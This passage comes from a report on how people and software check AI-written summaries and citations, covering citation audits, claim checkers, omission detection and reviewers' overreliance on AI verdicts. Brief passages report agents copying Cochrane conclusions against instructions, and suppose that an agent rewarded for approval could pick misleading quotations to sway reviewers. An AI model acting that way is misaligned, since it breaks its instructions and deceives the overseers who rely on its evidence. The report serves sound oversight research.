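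The journalists rated whole answers and counted several kinds of failure, so the 31% isn't a rate of unsupported claims. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which the broadcasters published alongside the study, lists 14 sourcing failures. Only one is a source that doesn't contain or support the claim, and others include missing sources, invented links and irrelevant sources. In one answer about the name "Gulf of America", Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The rest included a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called references that only look like research "ceremonial citations".

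Among answers that the BBC evaluated, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The comparison is rough because the two rounds used somewhat different methods and, in some cases, different versions of the products. The mid-2025 figures are also aging. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted them in July 2026, after newer models had replaced those in the study.

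In April 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated audit of the citations in seven language models' medical answers. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

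Those two rates suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same responses. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only about 17% of five-statement responses would have none, but more than half of GPT-4o's responses had none. A reader who finds that one citation doesn't support its claim therefore has good reason to check the others in the same answer.

Web search improved citation links more than it improved the support for claims. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that even with valid links, answers in the SourceCheckup audit often lacked full support. It says readers of medical answers should ask three separate questions: whether the source exists (which is all a working link shows), whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand.

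Deep-research tools search for longer and write reports with many more citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit et al., September 2025) audited several of these tools along with ordinary AI search engines. The share of citations that accurately supported their statements, which corresponds to citation precision, ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. Some deep-research tools cited sources thoroughly but made many statements that none of their listed sources supported. They also tended to give one-sided answers to debatable questions, which a reader can't detect by checking citations one at a time.

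### When the citations are right and the conclusion is wrong

Suppose five trials have tested a drug and only one found a benefit. An agent that reports only that trial, describes it correctly and links to it will score 100% on both citation measures, but its reader will be misled about the drug.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz et al., 2026) evaluates the conclusions agents reach rather than their citations. Its benchmark, SciConBench, draws questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and write a short conclusion. An agent answers the same question using the web, and software splits both its answer and the experts' conclusion into single facts.

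Precision and recall have different meanings here. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the agent's answer covers. Precision is

precision = S × (1 − K),

where S is the share of the agent's facts that the Cochrane review supports and K is the share that it contradicts. An answer with ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one, has a precision of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. The combined score, F1, is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. It is high only if both are.

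An agent with open web access can find the Cochrane review and copy its conclusion, and some agents did this despite instructions not to. The researchers therefore ran a second condition that blocked Cochrane pages and anything published after the review. They used 268 reviews that came out after the models' training data ended.

The best of the eight original systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.508 with open access and 0.337 with the review blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol, tested later, had the highest score with the review blocked, at 0.411. Depending on the system and condition, 44.8% to 84% of the original systems' answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

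These scores probably make the agents look somewhat worse than they are, because a true fact that the Cochrane review doesn't mention counts against precision. Human experts didn't attempt the task under the same restrictions, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95, which shows only that the scoring method can detect them. The individual labels are also uncertain, because two doctors judging precision agreed on only 69% of them.

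The contradictions are harder to dismiss because Jung and colleagues also tested three products on open-access reviews, where the tools could have read the right answer. At least one fact contradicted the review in 56.3% of answers from Google AI Overview, 59% from Google AI Mode and 50.8% from OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors.

The researchers read 20 agent logs to find out where such answers went wrong. In 18, the agent made mistakes in combining the evidence, such as presenting "very uncertain" findings as more certain or inventing effect sizes. Only six showed errors in finding or choosing sources. A reader could catch an invented effect size by opening the cited study, but she could notice that an agent had ignored four of the five drug trials only by searching for the other trials herself.

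## Software that compares a summary with its source

If reviewers had to open every source behind every claim, they would soon lose the time the agent saved them. Software can do part of the checking and show them the claims most likely to be wrong.

### How an automatic check works

The software first splits the summary into claims and fills in missing context. "Invoice matches the order, delivery confirmed" becomes "the invoice total equals the order total" and "the warehouse has confirmed that it received the goods". Next, it searches the source data for passages relevant to each claim. A model then judges whether those passages entail the claim (if they are true, it must be too), contradict it, or leave it open. The totals of $12,400 and $10,400 contradict the first claim, and the dispatch notice leaves the second open. The software flags both, ideally with the passages attached.

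Checking the parts of a summary separately helps because one wrong detail is easy to miss when the rest is correct. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested a checker they sell, which has two or three AI models check the parts of each claim and then combines their answers. On summaries of news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its models caught 21 when judging each summary as a whole. But checking every part can make the software too strict. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, the checker passed 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the same model alone. It sometimes failed to confirm a claim because of a trivial missing detail.

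How many errors the software catches also depends on whether it can find the relevant part of the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that a language model given only the most relevant 11% of a source caught 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors it caught by 2 to 5 percentage points. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) also reports that scores dropped when models had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources.

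A checker does little better than guessing without the source. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Guessing scores 50%. Three language models scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. In one example, an assistant answered that its retrieved passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A model given only this cautious answer found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it identified one that included a price range per square foot. Advani's AI judges, which tended to accept confident closing messages, made a similar mistake.

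### Matching text, entailment models and language-model judges

The simplest method is to search the source for an exact string of text. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, used ordinary code to confirm that quotations appeared in the passages they came from. This takes little computation but, as in the debate experiments, can't show that a quotation supports the claim. A later section covers displays that color-code matching quotations. Comparing numbers can produce errors because text can express or round the same amount in different ways. Hobbs and Hinson's checker had a rule that compared numbers, which rejected 29 unsupported claims but also 107 supported ones.

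An entailment model is usually a small language model trained on pairs of texts to recognize when one follows from the other. It can be nearly as accurate as a much larger general model. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), an entailment model called MiniCheck correctly judged 83.1% of about 3,000 human-labeled claims from biographies, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), researchers added more and more errors to a set of answers. Scores from an entailment model that checked the answers sentence by sentence generally followed the number of errors more closely than scores from language-model judges did.

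Entailment models can fail when a summary rewords its source, as most agent summaries do. Kumar and colleagues' entailment model found 92.7% of the errors in one set of answers, slightly more than a language model did, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But its balanced accuracy was only 52.2% on news summaries, which paraphrase heavily.

A language-model judge is a general model that developers prompt to compare a summary with its source. It can handle paraphrase and explain its verdict, but its standards depend on the prompt. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often marked claims false for any rounding of numbers until the researchers instructed it to allow minor rounding.

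### Accuracy in 2026

LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for these checkers, has 29,320 test claims from 11 datasets. People labeled each claim as supported or unsupported. As of November 15, 2026, the highest average balanced accuracy on its leaderboard was 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for their checker, which is effectively a tie. Checkers may score lower on new material, because the benchmark's labels are public and models could have seen them in training.

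Checkers also differ widely in the kinds of mistakes they make, which averages don't show. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson compared their checker with the three models it uses.

| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checker | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| First specialized model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second specialized model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
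| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The general-purpose model misses about a fifth of the unsupported claims, while the specialized models miss about a third. However, the general-purpose model wrongly flags twice as many supported claims. A company choosing a checker needs to know both error rates, preferably measured on its own documents.

### Commit messages that don't match the code

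A commit is a saved set of code changes, with a message describing them. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether six openly available models could recognize messages that don't match the code. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter real messages in one of seven ways, for example by naming the wrong file, describing a change that never happened or leaving out a real one.

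Sonnet 4 then wrote its own description of each code change. The researchers kept an altered message only if it disagreed with that description, and an original only if it agreed. This left 19,967 inconsistent messages and 32,160 consistent ones. In a manual check of 700 altered messages, 694 were truly inconsistent. The filter probably made the test easier than real reviews, because it removed any mismatch that Sonnet 4 couldn't recognize.

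On average, the models caught 63.8% of the inconsistent messages and passed 85.95% of the consistent ones. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20B, caught 80% and passed 89%. The study's abstract swaps the two averages, giving recall as 85.95% and specificity as 63.8%. The detailed results show the swap, because the detection rates for the seven kinds of error, weighted by the number of examples, average to the figures in the column labeled specificity.

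The models did best on wrong file names, catching an average of 73%, and worst on false statements about a change's purpose, at 47%. In one case, the message described removing a debugging line "for improved monitoring", when the original commit had removed it to fix a bug. None of the prompting methods tested exposed the false explanation. The code change showed that the line was removed but not why, so checking such a claim requires another source, such as the bug report.

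### When most flags are wrong

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. A checker flags 80% of the unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the supported ones (its specificity).

| | Unsupported claims (20) | Supported claims (980) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags, about a quarter, are right. The checker makes few mistakes on supported claims, but there are so many of them that its false alarms outnumber the errors it catches. In general,

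share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)),

where p is the share of claims that are unsupported, s the sensitivity and t the specificity. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would be right in 80% of its flags. With only 20, it would need a specificity of 98.4% for half of its flags to be right.

The flags are still useful because a flagged claim has a 25% chance of being unsupported, compared with 2% for a claim picked at random and 0.4% for one the checker passed. At two minutes per claim, the clerk could check the 65 flagged claims in a little over two hours, while checking all 1,000 would take her 33 hours.

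Benchmarks often contain far more errors than ordinary work. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, 38% of the messages were inconsistent, and about 82% of the messages that gpt-oss-20B flagged were actually inconsistent. Gong and colleagues rated only 1.7% of real pull requests as highly inconsistent. If the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at that rate, only about 11% of its flags would be right.

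A checker with a higher benchmark score can create more wasted work for reviewers. One of the LLM-AggreFact datasets contains 16,371 claims, about 8% of them unsupported. At Hobbs and Hinson's rates, the first specialized model would raise about 1,001 correct flags and 1,102 false ones. Their combined checker has higher balanced accuracy on this dataset (87.8% against 85.8%), but would raise 1,152 correct flags and 2,280 false ones. A reviewer would have to check about eight more false alarms for each additional error it caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do.

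Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. Flags could also make a reviewer read the rest of a summary less carefully. Suppose the clerk would catch 12 of the 20 errors by reading everything without help. If she confirms the 16 correct flags and reads the other claims as carefully as before, she should catch about 18. If she reads only the flagged claims, she can catch at most 16. If the checker found only half the errors, she would catch at most 10 this way, fewer than the 12 she would catch alone.

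She could check a sample of the unflagged claims, but rare errors are hard to find this way. A random 100 of the 935 would have only a 36% chance of including any of the four missed errors.

### Why omissions are harder

A checker may need only one passage from the source to expose a false claim. But an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), so the checker has to read the whole source and decide which facts matter. Just listing what is missing doesn't help, because any summary leaves out most of its source, usually for good reason.

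*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were worse at detecting missing facts in clinical notes than at detecting additions or changes. The researchers paired accurate notes with copies that contained one error, then had models compare each note with the transcript of the consultation. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed copy got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or changed, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact had been removed. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%. Different wording and repeated votes didn't solve the problem. Doctors may not share this weakness, since they caught omissions about as often as other errors in an earlier study that the paper cites.

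*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. A small model caught 71% of the wrong entries that researchers had added but only 10% of the correct ones they had removed. A model ten times larger recovered 37.5% of the missing entries but also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each complete list.

Unlike an ordinary claim check, which starts from the summary, a coverage check lists the important facts in the source and looks for each one in the summary. The list gives the checker specific facts to look for. When Fox and colleagues checked each fact separately, the software flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. This was a clear improvement, but most notes with omissions still went unflagged. Both methods failed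 when another part of the note repeated the missing fact, for example when a doctor's conclusion mentioned a finding that was no longer in the examination section.

Someone also has to decide which facts belong on the list. Two models that graded the importance of the same clinical details barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher, at 0.66, with a written guide that included definitions, though that test used a different pair of models and different details.

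*OmitEHR* (2026) learns from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, instead of using such a guide. It predicts which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include, then flags any that the AI summary doesn't cover. In 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two doctors considered important, compared with 3.3 for a method based entirely on language models. These counts don't show how many omissions it missed, and because it learned from clinicians' summaries, it may overlook facts that clinicians tend to leave out.

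For routine work, a company can list in advance the facts a summary must include. Every payment summary might have to include the order total, the invoice total, the date on the warehouse receipt and the supplier's account number. A summary that read only "Invoice and order are both on file. Pay." would then fail the check because it includes none of these.

Short sources also make omissions easier to find. The code changes in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* averaged 36 lines, and the three most accurate models it tested caught 73% to 85% of the messages that left out a significant change. They still caught more of the messages that described an invented change, at 84% to 96%. The test included only 176 omissions, so the exact difference is uncertain.

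### Summaries of summaries

When a source is too long for a model to read at once, the model can summarize each part and then summarize the summaries. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-3 summarize entire books this way. Dividing the work also let people judge each step without reading the whole book.

However, checking each step against its immediate input doesn't guarantee that the final summary matches the book. If the first step changes "the supplier may deliver in March" to "the supplier will deliver in March", the next step can copy the mistake and still pass its check. If the first step drops a fact, later steps can't recover it.

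A checker should therefore use the original text both to verify the final claims and to check coverage. If each final sentence linked to the original passages, the reviewer wouldn't have to search through the intermediate summaries. The same applies when a main agent summarizes reports from subagents.

### Conclusions that are too broad

A summary can also turn a limited finding into a general rule. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, *Royal Society Open Science*, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted a conclusion as generalized if it left out how many or which people the result applied to, stated the result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

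In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the trial's dose, duration and comparison with a placebo, and its claim about safety goes beyond the stated result. A checker that looks for a broadly matching passage may still accept it, because the drug, patients and direction of effect are correct.

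Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20% had generalized conclusions. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the share of summaries with such conclusions was 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65% for ChatGPT-4o and 89% for Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3's share was about four and a half times that of the original abstracts. Inside Higher Ed reported that its summaries were 39 times as likely as the originals to generalize, but that figure is an odds ratio.

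Overall, telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. The share of ChatGPT-4o's summaries with such conclusions rose to 80%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24%. The researchers also concluded that newer models tended to do worse, but with the simple request this was mainly true of ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3. ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek generalized in 41% and 46% of their summaries, less often than the older GPT-4 Turbo (50%). All these models are now out of date.

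Some of the broader conclusions may be justified, because Peters and Chin-Yee compared them with the original wording and didn't judge whether the evidence supported a wider claim. They counted even a change from past to present tense as broadening. A reviewer deciding on a treatment still needs to know about such changes. A checker could help by listing the limits in the source passage, such as the dose, group and period, and checking whether the claim includes each one.

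### When the checker and the author make the same mistakes

A second model helps only if it catches the first model's errors. Pavlíček and colleagues describe earlier research in which pairs of models answered multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas chance alone would produce a match a third of the time. The overlap was greater when the models came from the same developer and when both were accurate. More capable models may therefore be less independent as checks on each other.

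Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which some models quoted evidence for or against a claim and another model judged what each quotation showed. In an early version, one small model filled every role and reached a verdict on 50 claims. It got 22 wrong, all of them among the 25 it had misjudged without the procedure.

The main experiment, on 300 other claims, used an auditor from Google's Gemma family of models instead of one from the Qwen family. The verdicts were no more accurate (77% against 79%), and their errors overlapped just as much with those of a Qwen model working alone. Using a larger Qwen model as the auditor didn't help either.

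Agreement between models can still be informative. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two models from different companies both rated 5,911 claims as supported with high confidence, and they were wrong about 74. A reviewer could reasonably give such claims less attention, though models from different companies may still tend to make the same mistakes.

Some shared mistakes come from the evidence rather than the models. An outdated order that matches the invoice will mislead both the clerk and any checker that doesn't get the current order directly from the company's purchasing system.

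## Which form of evidence helps reviewers catch errors

Software can also help the clerk check the summary herself. It can show her the whole invoice and order, only the passages that mention totals, or a short quotation from each. A second AI can explain why the summary is right or wrong, give a verdict with a confidence score, or argue both sides. She still has to judge whether the totals match if she sees quotations, but she can agree with a verdict without comparing them.

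In controlled experiments since 2023, people have generally been less likely to accept an AI's mistakes when they saw source text than when they saw the AI's explanation and verdict. The effect of source text on their overall accuracy is less certain and depends on how practiced they are and how often the AI is right.

### Source text compared with explanations

Participants in Irons and colleagues' study checked AI-generated answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals. Each article had five answers, about details such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers produced the wrong answers by asking a language model for plausible but false ones.

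People with an AI explanation worked fastest but accepted the most answers. Their average time for a correct judgment was 25.4 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for people with three retrieved passages and 45.8 seconds for people with the full article.

The catch rates given earlier for this study are arithmetic, based on its averages for accuracy and acceptance. People accept both the right answers they don't reject and the wrong ones they miss, so

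acceptance = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − C),

where p is the share of wrong answers (30% here), F the false rejection rate and C the catch rate. Subtracting this from the earlier formula for accuracy gives C, and adding the two gives F.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Catch rate (estimate) | False rejection rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
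| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The study plots accuracy on wrong answers in a chart without printing the values, but its statistical tests are consistent with these estimates. The explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the article group and 1.78 below the passage group on those answers.

All three catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because they cover only participants who opened all or most of the help they were given. The researchers excluded a participant's answers on an article if the participant never opened it or, in the other two groups, opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They also replaced anyone who had two or more articles excluded for this reason or for rushing.

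The explanations were also biased. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. An impartial checker might have misled people less often, so the 41% is a better guide to what happens when an agent defends its own work.

The form of help made no significant difference to accuracy on short factual answers, such as a location. On answers that listed or summarized several points, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A few passages may not contain everything a reviewer needs to check a summary. For example, the clerk could confirm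 an invoice total from one passage and miss a credit note on the next page.

An earlier experiment found a similar weakness in explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) split 80 online workers into five groups of 16 and had each worker judge 20 claims. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Half were true, and each required at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check.

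One group saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by the 2023 version of ChatGPT, a pair of explanations for and against the claim, or the passages together with the single explanation. The verdict in ChatGPT's single explanation was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right when that verdict was correct and when it was wrong.

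| Help | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), and much higher than without help (59%). People with explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

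Adding passages to the explanation didn't solve the problem. People who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they had probably read the passages, but when ChatGPT was wrong they were right only 43% of the time. People who had only the passages were right 54% of the time, though with 16 people per group, this difference is weak evidence that adding the explanation made people less accurate.

People who saw opposing explanations followed ChatGPT's mistakes less often, but they were also less accurate when it was right, because it could write a convincing argument for a false claim. In one case, it supported a false claim about a baseball manager by inventing his place in the all-time rankings.

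These results also show why overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between passages and explanations. If q is the share of claims on which the AI is right, the two forms of help produce equal accuracy when

0.87q + 0.35(1 − q) = 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q),

which gives a q of about 70%. If the AI is right more often than that, explanations produce more correct decisions overall, even though people still miss most of its errors. A company that measured only accuracy could therefore decide to remove the source text as its AI improved, and its reviewers would then catch fewer of the remaining mistakes.

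### Help on cases where the AI is unsure

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested more forms of help on a harder set of cases. They collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers took the majority label as correct.

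The researchers then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences. It split each one into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. The model's confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

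The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no help from the AI, were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time.

Jain and colleagues focused on these 280 sentences because human judgment was most useful there. They compared ten conditions, with a separate group of about 72 people in each. One group had no help, and eight saw different combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The tenth saw a simple debate, with two AI outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Here are the results for five of the groups.

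| Help | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (estimate) |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

(One chart's caption gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears in the statistical appendix and fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.)

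Search results with quotations were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They made people more accurate when the AI was right and had no significant effect when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did better when the AI was right, but their overall score implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, far less often than people without help.

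Confidence scores didn't prevent this overreliance. The scores on these sentences were between 50% and 62%, which correctly indicated that the AI might well be wrong, and the screen also showed written warnings. People still followed the AI's mistakes significantly more often when they saw the reasoning, verdicts and scores together, or a verdict and score without the reasoning. When they saw only the overall verdict, the drop in their accuracy on the AI's mistakes was not statistically significant.

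The AI seems to have helped mainly by selecting quotations. People who saw only the search results took the longest of any group but were no more accurate than people without help.

Choosing the quotations also gives the AI some influence over the reviewer, even if she never sees its verdict. Each set of quotations came from a run that had reached the AI's majority verdict, so when that verdict was wrong, the run had reached the wrong conclusion too. People did no worse in those cases, which is reassuring. But nobody had trained this AI to get its conclusions approved, and an agent rewarded for approval might learn to choose more misleading quotations.

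The benefit of quotations is also less certain than the result suggests. The comparison with the unassisted group had a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine such comparisons. A Bonferroni correction, a standard but strict way to account for multiple tests, would require a p-value below about 0.006 for significance.

The debate may have failed partly because of its design. The debate screen had twice as much text as any other, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides. People in this study could also search the web, so the debate gave them less new information than it gave judges in the debate experiments that worked best, who saw only what the debaters quoted.

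### Skilled and motivated reviewers

Jain and colleagues also tested dividing the work between the AI and people. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3% when people had no help, and to 91.3% when they had search results and quotations. The help added only two percentage points because people judged only 15% of the sentences. On those, their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time with help, compared with 71.3% without it.

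Practice probably explains part of that increase. The people with quotations could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the people without help came from the first round. When the researchers later repeated the experiment with the same pool, unassisted people judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining people's votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with quotations, a difference that was no longer significant.

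Practiced people did worse with the most extensive help. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time on their own and 70% when they saw the quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. They still did better than the AI alone, so following it more often could easily make them less accurate. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the results on, so the combined system might do slightly worse on new material.

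Extra pay had little effect. In another test, people could double their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Unassisted accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 68.9% with this bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the bonus, people who saw quotations were still right more often (72.4%) than people without assistance, but the benefit was no longer significant. People who saw reasoning and verdicts continued to follow the AI's mistakes even with the bonus.

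A company that starts showing quotations to new reviewers should therefore test whether the quotations still help after a few months. It has more reason to be cautious about showing verdicts, which misled both new and practiced people when the AI was unsure.

### Links from phrases to the source

A reviewer can also have the full source if the software takes her straight to the relevant part. A phrase-level link does this by connecting a few words or a number in the summary to the passage or table cell behind it.

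In SymGen, a language model writes a summary with placeholders such as "visitor.city" instead of values, and ordinary software fills them in from a table. Readers can hover over a value to see which cell it came from. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 99% of these links led to the right cell. A program that searched the table for matching values chose the right cell less than half the time, because the same number can appear in many places.

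They then asked 60 people to compare summaries of basketball games with tables of statistics. Each person checked four summaries, two with links and two without. The links didn't help people find more errors or make them more accurate, but people decided about 20% faster and felt about 5% more confident with them.

The kind of error in the test may have limited the benefit. To create a wrong summary, the researchers replaced one placeholder with another whose value was different but within two units. A link on the wrong number would lead to a cell containing that same number, so the reader would have to notice that the cell was for, say, the wrong player. The payment agent's link to last year's order creates the same problem, because the number in the summary matches the one on the linked page.

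Links had a much larger effect on accuracy in a study of medical notes. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) showed people a doctor's note beside a summary by GPT-4. With the links turned on, moving the cursor over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. The researchers chose some summaries in which GPT-4 had contradicted the note or added something that wasn't in it.

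When a question concerned one of these errors, people answered correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without. Those with links took 1.8 minutes, compared with 2.9 for those without. When experts had already corrected the summary and links, the scores were 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 20 people completed the study, so the percentages for summaries with errors represent 28 and 5 correct answers out of 40. The questions were also deliberately tricky, and an answer counted as correct only if the person selected every right option from a list of five.

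Still, having the source data in view doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find the sentence that contradicts the summary. Without links, most people gave a wrong answer, even though they had the full note on their screens and a typical note was only about 300 words long. They were also about as confident in their answers as when they had the links.

The two studies' results may differ because the participants had different goals. The basketball participants knew that a summary might contain an error, and the researchers paid them for each correct judgment, so they had good reason to search the table even without links. The medical participants could answer their questions from the summary. Links may improve accuracy mainly for readers who wouldn't otherwise look closely at the source, and mainly save time for those who would.

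Software that adds links to free text also makes more mistakes than software that fills in numbers from a table. Medical experts checked 159 links from Kambhamettu and colleagues' system and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 connected phrases with slightly different meanings, and 12 were wrong. The researchers warn that a wrong link could make readers think an unrelated passage supports a claim. Experts needed 10 to 25 minutes to check each summary and its links against the original note, so it would be impractical for a company to have them check every summary.

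Even accurate links may make a summary look more reliable than it is. *HoT* (2025) tested color-coded highlights that matched facts in a question with the parts of an AI's answer that used them. People had up to two minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. With highlights, they took nearly 25% less time and were better at recognizing correct answers, but the highlights also tended to make them believe an answer was right.

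Newer designs make it easier to find evidence against a claim. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that splits a complex sentence into separate claims and shows excerpts that support or contradict each one. The reader can jump to any excerpt in its original document. If the clerk's screen showed the invoice total as support and the order total as a contradiction, she could see the discrepancy without searching for it.

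Links from the source to the summary could help reviewers find omissions. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' interface, a reader can hold down a key to highlight every source passage that is linked to the summary. Unhighlighted passages are probably missing from the summary, and the reader can scan them for anything important. The study didn't test whether people find omissions this way, though two participants pointed out passages in the notes that they wanted to understand but the summary hadn't covered.

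### Why verdicts mislead people who have the evidence

A verdict lets a reviewer finish the task without forming her own opinion. Irons and colleagues relate their results to earlier research on automation, which found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information but become worse at noticing its errors when it also recommends a decision. By that account, source passages save the reviewer the work of searching, while an explanation that ends in a verdict can replace her judgment.

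People may also judge an explanation by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers showed people chains of reasoning with known flaws. Agreement with the model's answer was the strongest predictor of trust, even when the reasoning was faulty. People also tended to accept missing steps because they assumed the steps were too obvious to mention.

Comments from Si and colleagues' participants support this account. When they followed a wrong explanation, they often wrote that it looked convincing, especially if it contained quotations, or that they had no knowledge of the topic to check it against. When they rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave facts that confirmed it.

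Readers can't count on such obvious contradictions, especially from newer models, which probably make fewer of them. When people who also had the Wikipedia passages correctly rejected a wrong explanation, they relied on the passages 63.5% of the time. The passages gave them a reason to disagree that didn't depend on ChatGPT making a second mistake.

An explanation can also make the original answer seem more trustworthy. In Irons and colleagues' study, all three groups trusted their supporting material about equally. But people with explanations rated their trust in the AI that wrote the answers at an average of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with passages. The answers were equally reliable in all three groups.

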